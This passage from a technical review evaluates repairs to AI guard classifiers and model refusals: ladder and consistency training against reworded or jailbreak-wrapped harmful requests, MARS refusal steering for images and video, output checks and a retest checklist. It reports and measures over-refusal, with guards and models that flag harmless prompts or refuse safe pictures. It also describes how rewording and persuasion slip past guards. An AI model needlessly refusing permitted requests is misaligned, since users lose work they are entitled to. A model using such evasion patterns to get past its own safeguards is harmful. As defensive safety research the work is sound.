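These additions cut the XSTest rate from 9.4% to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive requests fell again, from 36% to 23%. This tradeoff might be more acceptable to an operator whose users often ask about sensitive subjects than to one who expects deliberate evasion.

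Loosening the original guard's threshold, without any training, improves detection on unfamiliar harmful sets at least as much as the final recipe does. If the original guard may flag 2% of ordinary harmless prompts instead of 1%, it catches 53% of the other harmful sets and flags 1.6% of XSTest. The final recipe catches 52% and flags 4.8%. The recipe's gain on indirect requests is much harder to match with a looser threshold. The original guard catches only 68% of those requests even when it may flag 10% of ordinary prompts.

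The test ladders also came from the same rewriter and instructions as the training ladders, so the 89% result is for new requests in a familiar style. The 11-point gain on the other sets is a better guide to performance on unfamiliar styles. Karne found the same pattern with Llama Guard 3. Training on both ladders raised the share of indirect requests it caught from 5% to about 90%. False positives were worse, at 30% of XSTest, but the final recipe reduced them to 13%.

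### Training for consistent verdicts

Ladder training needs a label for every example. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, describe a method that needs only paraphrases. They worked with guards that judge a chatbot's answers, so they paraphrased answers and not requests. For each set of n paraphrases, training reduces this loss:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n

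Here pᵢ is the probability the guard assigns to paraphrase i being safe, and t is a single target computed from the guard's scores for the set of paraphrases. The loss is zero when every paraphrase gets the target score.

Consistency alone doesn't make a guard accurate, because a guard that calls everything safe is perfectly consistent. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score as the target, scores drifted towards "safe" and accuracy on a separate test fell slightly.

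The preferred target depends on how the paraphrases' scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, which keeps it near the less safe majority. If a few score much less safe, it is the 75th percentile, and if the scores are roughly symmetrical, it is the 40th. The target therefore stays close to most of the scores and away from the unusual ones. This is sensible when an unusual score is a mistake, but if only one wording led the guard to detect real harm, the training would teach it to miss that harm.

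Pinneri and Louizos trained six guards this way. They measured the label flip rate, the share of answers for which at least one paraphrase changed the verdict. The average rate fell from 28–51% before training, depending on the guard, to 7–25% afterwards. Accuracy on the separate test changed by −0.1 to +3.3 percentage points, so the guards had not become consistent simply by calling everything safe.

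The averages may overstate how common flips are in real use. They give equal weight to answers the guard had rated unsafe with high confidence, answers it had rated with low confidence, and answers it had rated safe with high confidence. In the last group, fewer than 1% changed verdict even before training. If most real answers belong to that group, an operator would see far fewer flips than the averages suggest.

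On new styles, including legal language and pirate talk, all six guards flipped their confident "unsafe" ratings less often after training, but three of them flipped their confident "safe" ratings more often.

The method needs no human labels, but it needs paraphrases that keep the meaning. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, wrote and checked them. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning. A much stricter setting raised this to 92%, but the model then accepted only about 7% of the close pairs. One published example treats "Don't let anyone in" as equivalent to "Prevent any unauthorized access", although the second would let authorized people in. Training a filter to score such pairs alike teaches it to ignore a real difference.

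A developer could apply the same loss to paraphrased requests, but ordinary paraphrases seldom make a request much more or less explicit, so the training sets would have to include indirect versions. Even then, a guard that missed most versions of a request might learn to miss all of them, a problem that labelled ladders avoid.

Consistency training can also repair the chatbot itself. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) has the model answer a plain request, then trains it to give the same answer when the request is surrounded by text meant to get past its refusals. If the model complied with the plain request instead of refusing it, the training would carry that over too. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses 100 harmful requests for this kind of training and 100 different ones for testing. Both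 sets have the same format, so success on the test shows that the repair works for new requests but doesn't show whether it works for new kinds of rewording.

### Using text refusals on images and video

The direct way to repair a modality effect is safety training in the other modality, but harmful images and videos are harder to collect than harmful text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* presents MARS (Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering), which uses only text to find the refusal direction. MARS changes the model's activations as it answers and requires no training.

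To find a refusal direction, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless text requests from the average for harmful ones, as Karne did for the harm direction. They started with 100 of each and kept only those that the model had answered or refused as expected. When they applied this direction directly to pictures, models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones at most of the points they tried in the network. But the models also refused many safe images. Qwen3-VL refused 97.9% of unsafe images and 14.8% of safe ones, and another model, Molmo2, refused 99.2% of safe ones. This happened because the activations for pictures pointed towards refusal whatever the pictures showed, which may be related to the extra refusals that a blank image caused in Qwen3-VL. To correct for this, the researchers averaged the activations for 128 plain images in random colours and subtracted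 that average from the activations for each picture.

MARS then pushes the activations towards refusal if the corrected reading is above zero:

push = r × d̂ if (h − m) · d̂ > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here h is the activation for the current input, m is the average for the plain images, and d̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The size of the push, r, is the distance from the corrected activation to the nearer of the two text averages. A reading barely above zero can therefore trigger a large push, so a small error can cause a needless refusal.

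The table shows results without and with MARS. For images, the models had to write captions. The MMMU column gives the percentage of correct answers on a test of difficult questions about pictures. The other columns give refusal rates in percent.

| Model | Unsafe images | Safe images | Unsafe videos | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2 → 78.5 | 0.1 → 2.2 | 28.8 → 88.2 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
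| Qwen3.5 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 26.2 → 78.2 | 50.8 → 38.2 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 0.1 → 7.3 | 28.8 → 69.2 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 0.5 → 10.3 | 4.7 → 11.9 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Gemma 3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 0.1 → 1.3 | not tested | 39.8 → 39.8 |

The largest gain on video was 59.4 points, for Qwen3-VL. The video test paired unsafe videos with harmless-sounding questions, and the paper gives no refusal rate for harmless videos, so it is unknown whether the model also refuses more of those. On images, InternVL3.5 refused one in ten safe pictures, and Qwen3.5 gave a quarter fewer correct answers on MMMU. The researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, so these rates don't measure harmful compliance.

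Training on images isn't always a safer choice. In the same tests, Gemma 3 with SASA, which trains a classifier on harmful multimodal data, refused 90.0% of unsafe images but also 71.1% of safe ones.

### What transfer implies about a cross-modal gap

With MARS, Qwen3-VL refused 78.5% of unsafe images and 2.2% of safe ones, although the refusal direction came entirely from text. This difference is better evidence that text refusals transfer than the higher refusal rate on unsafe images alone, because a strong enough push towards refusal will make a model refuse almost anything. The model must already have connected what the pictures showed with some of what makes it refuse text, so its low refusal rate without MARS doesn't mean that its safety training was confined to text.

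Even when transfer succeeds, the wording could still be the reason the pictures failed to trigger refusals. The same paper has a comparison that makes this likely for one test set, HADES, which pairs harmful images with typed questions. The researchers kept the images and replaced the harmful questions with a neutral one about the activity shown. Refusals fell from 94.7% to 62.0% for Qwen3-VL and from 85.7% to 17.9% for Gemma 3. With MARS, they rose to 98.3% and 59.2%. The harmful questions may have added information, but adding a picture can't have caused the drop, because a picture was present both times.

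In this case, MARS mostly restored refusals that the models had lost when the words changed. A tester who saw only the gain from MARS might conclude instead that it had closed a cross-modal gap. The gain shows that the repair works, but only a crossed design can show whether wording or modality caused the failure.

### Checking the result

A check on the finished image only has to recognise feet, whatever the request called them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested an output check on text. Attackers tried to make a model reveal secret values, and a filter searched each answer for them. None of the values got through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The operator knew exactly which strings to look for, but no such list exists for harmful advice, so an output check for it usually relies on a guard classifier, which can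 make mistakes.

The answer still needs checking when the request looks harmless. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026), reviewing only the answers to prompts rated at least slightly harmful would have found 77% of the harmful answers and missed the 32 that followed prompts rated harmless.

An output guard can also depend too much on the request. Most guards read the request along with the answer, since "yes, that's safe" means little without the question. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a company report, describes a test of such a guard on pairs of answers to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. The guard judged both answers correctly in only 13.9% of pairs, while tossing a coin for each answer would give 25%. In its training data, 98% of unsafe answers were unsafe from the first word, so the guard could usually predict the label from the request and ignore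 the answer.

Lenin and colleagues retrained the guard on 106,043 new answers, about half of them unsafe. Half of the unsafe answers began safely and turned harmful later. Averaged with the original guard, the retrained version scored 83.6 on F1, up from 72.8, and made 38% fewer false positives. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Before retraining, rewording a request could have changed this guard's verdict on the same answer, which an output check should avoid. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Refusal Looks Safe* that guards that read answers can also respond to surface cues instead of content.

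Output checks also act late. A chatbot usually shows its answer as it writes, so a user may have read the harmful part before the check finishes. Holding back the whole answer prevents this but makes users wait. A guard that scores each word as it appears can stop the answer sooner, but it has to work from incomplete sentences. If the model can also take actions, such as sending an email, a check on its final answer comes too late to stop them.

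For these reasons, an output check works best as an addition to an input check. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared filtering the request, the answer, and both. Checking only the answer gave users the most useful responses, because the model handled many risky requests safely without help. Checking both reduced users' exposure to harmful content. The better choice depends on how much harm an operator can tolerate in exchange for fewer needless blocks.

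### A list for the retest

The tester should run the same tests before and after a repair, and include the following:

1. Unseen requests. Divide the data by request, so that every version of a test request stays out of training, and remove near-copies from outside test sets. Karne had to drop 313 of 2,000 prompts from one such set. The number of test requests matters too. With 105, the 95% interval around the 89% result runs from 83% to 94%.

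2. Unseen kinds of rewording. Include at least one style that played no part in the repair, such as persuasion after ladder training. Translation is another good candidate. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), most guards for AI agents hardly reacted to English paraphrases, and every guard that changed its verdicts at all did so more under translation.

3. Harmless controls. Use ordinary requests, indirect ones, and ones with alarming words, and report each group separately. One of Karne's training sets had harmless examples only of the alarming kind. The resulting guard flagged just 0.3% of XSTest, which looks excellent, but it caught only 18% of the other harmful sets.

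4. A fixed false positive rate. Training can shift all of a guard's scores, so reset the threshold on the same harmless prompts before comparing results, and keep those prompts out of training. Compare the repaired guard with the original at a looser threshold as well. The finding in the title of *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) also comes from a comparison at a matched false alarm rate.

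5. Both modalities. Send plain and reworded requests as text and as pictures, with harmless requests in each form. For an output check, add pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request. If a repair raises refusals of harmful pictures and harmless pictures equally, the model has only become more reluctant to respond to pictures.
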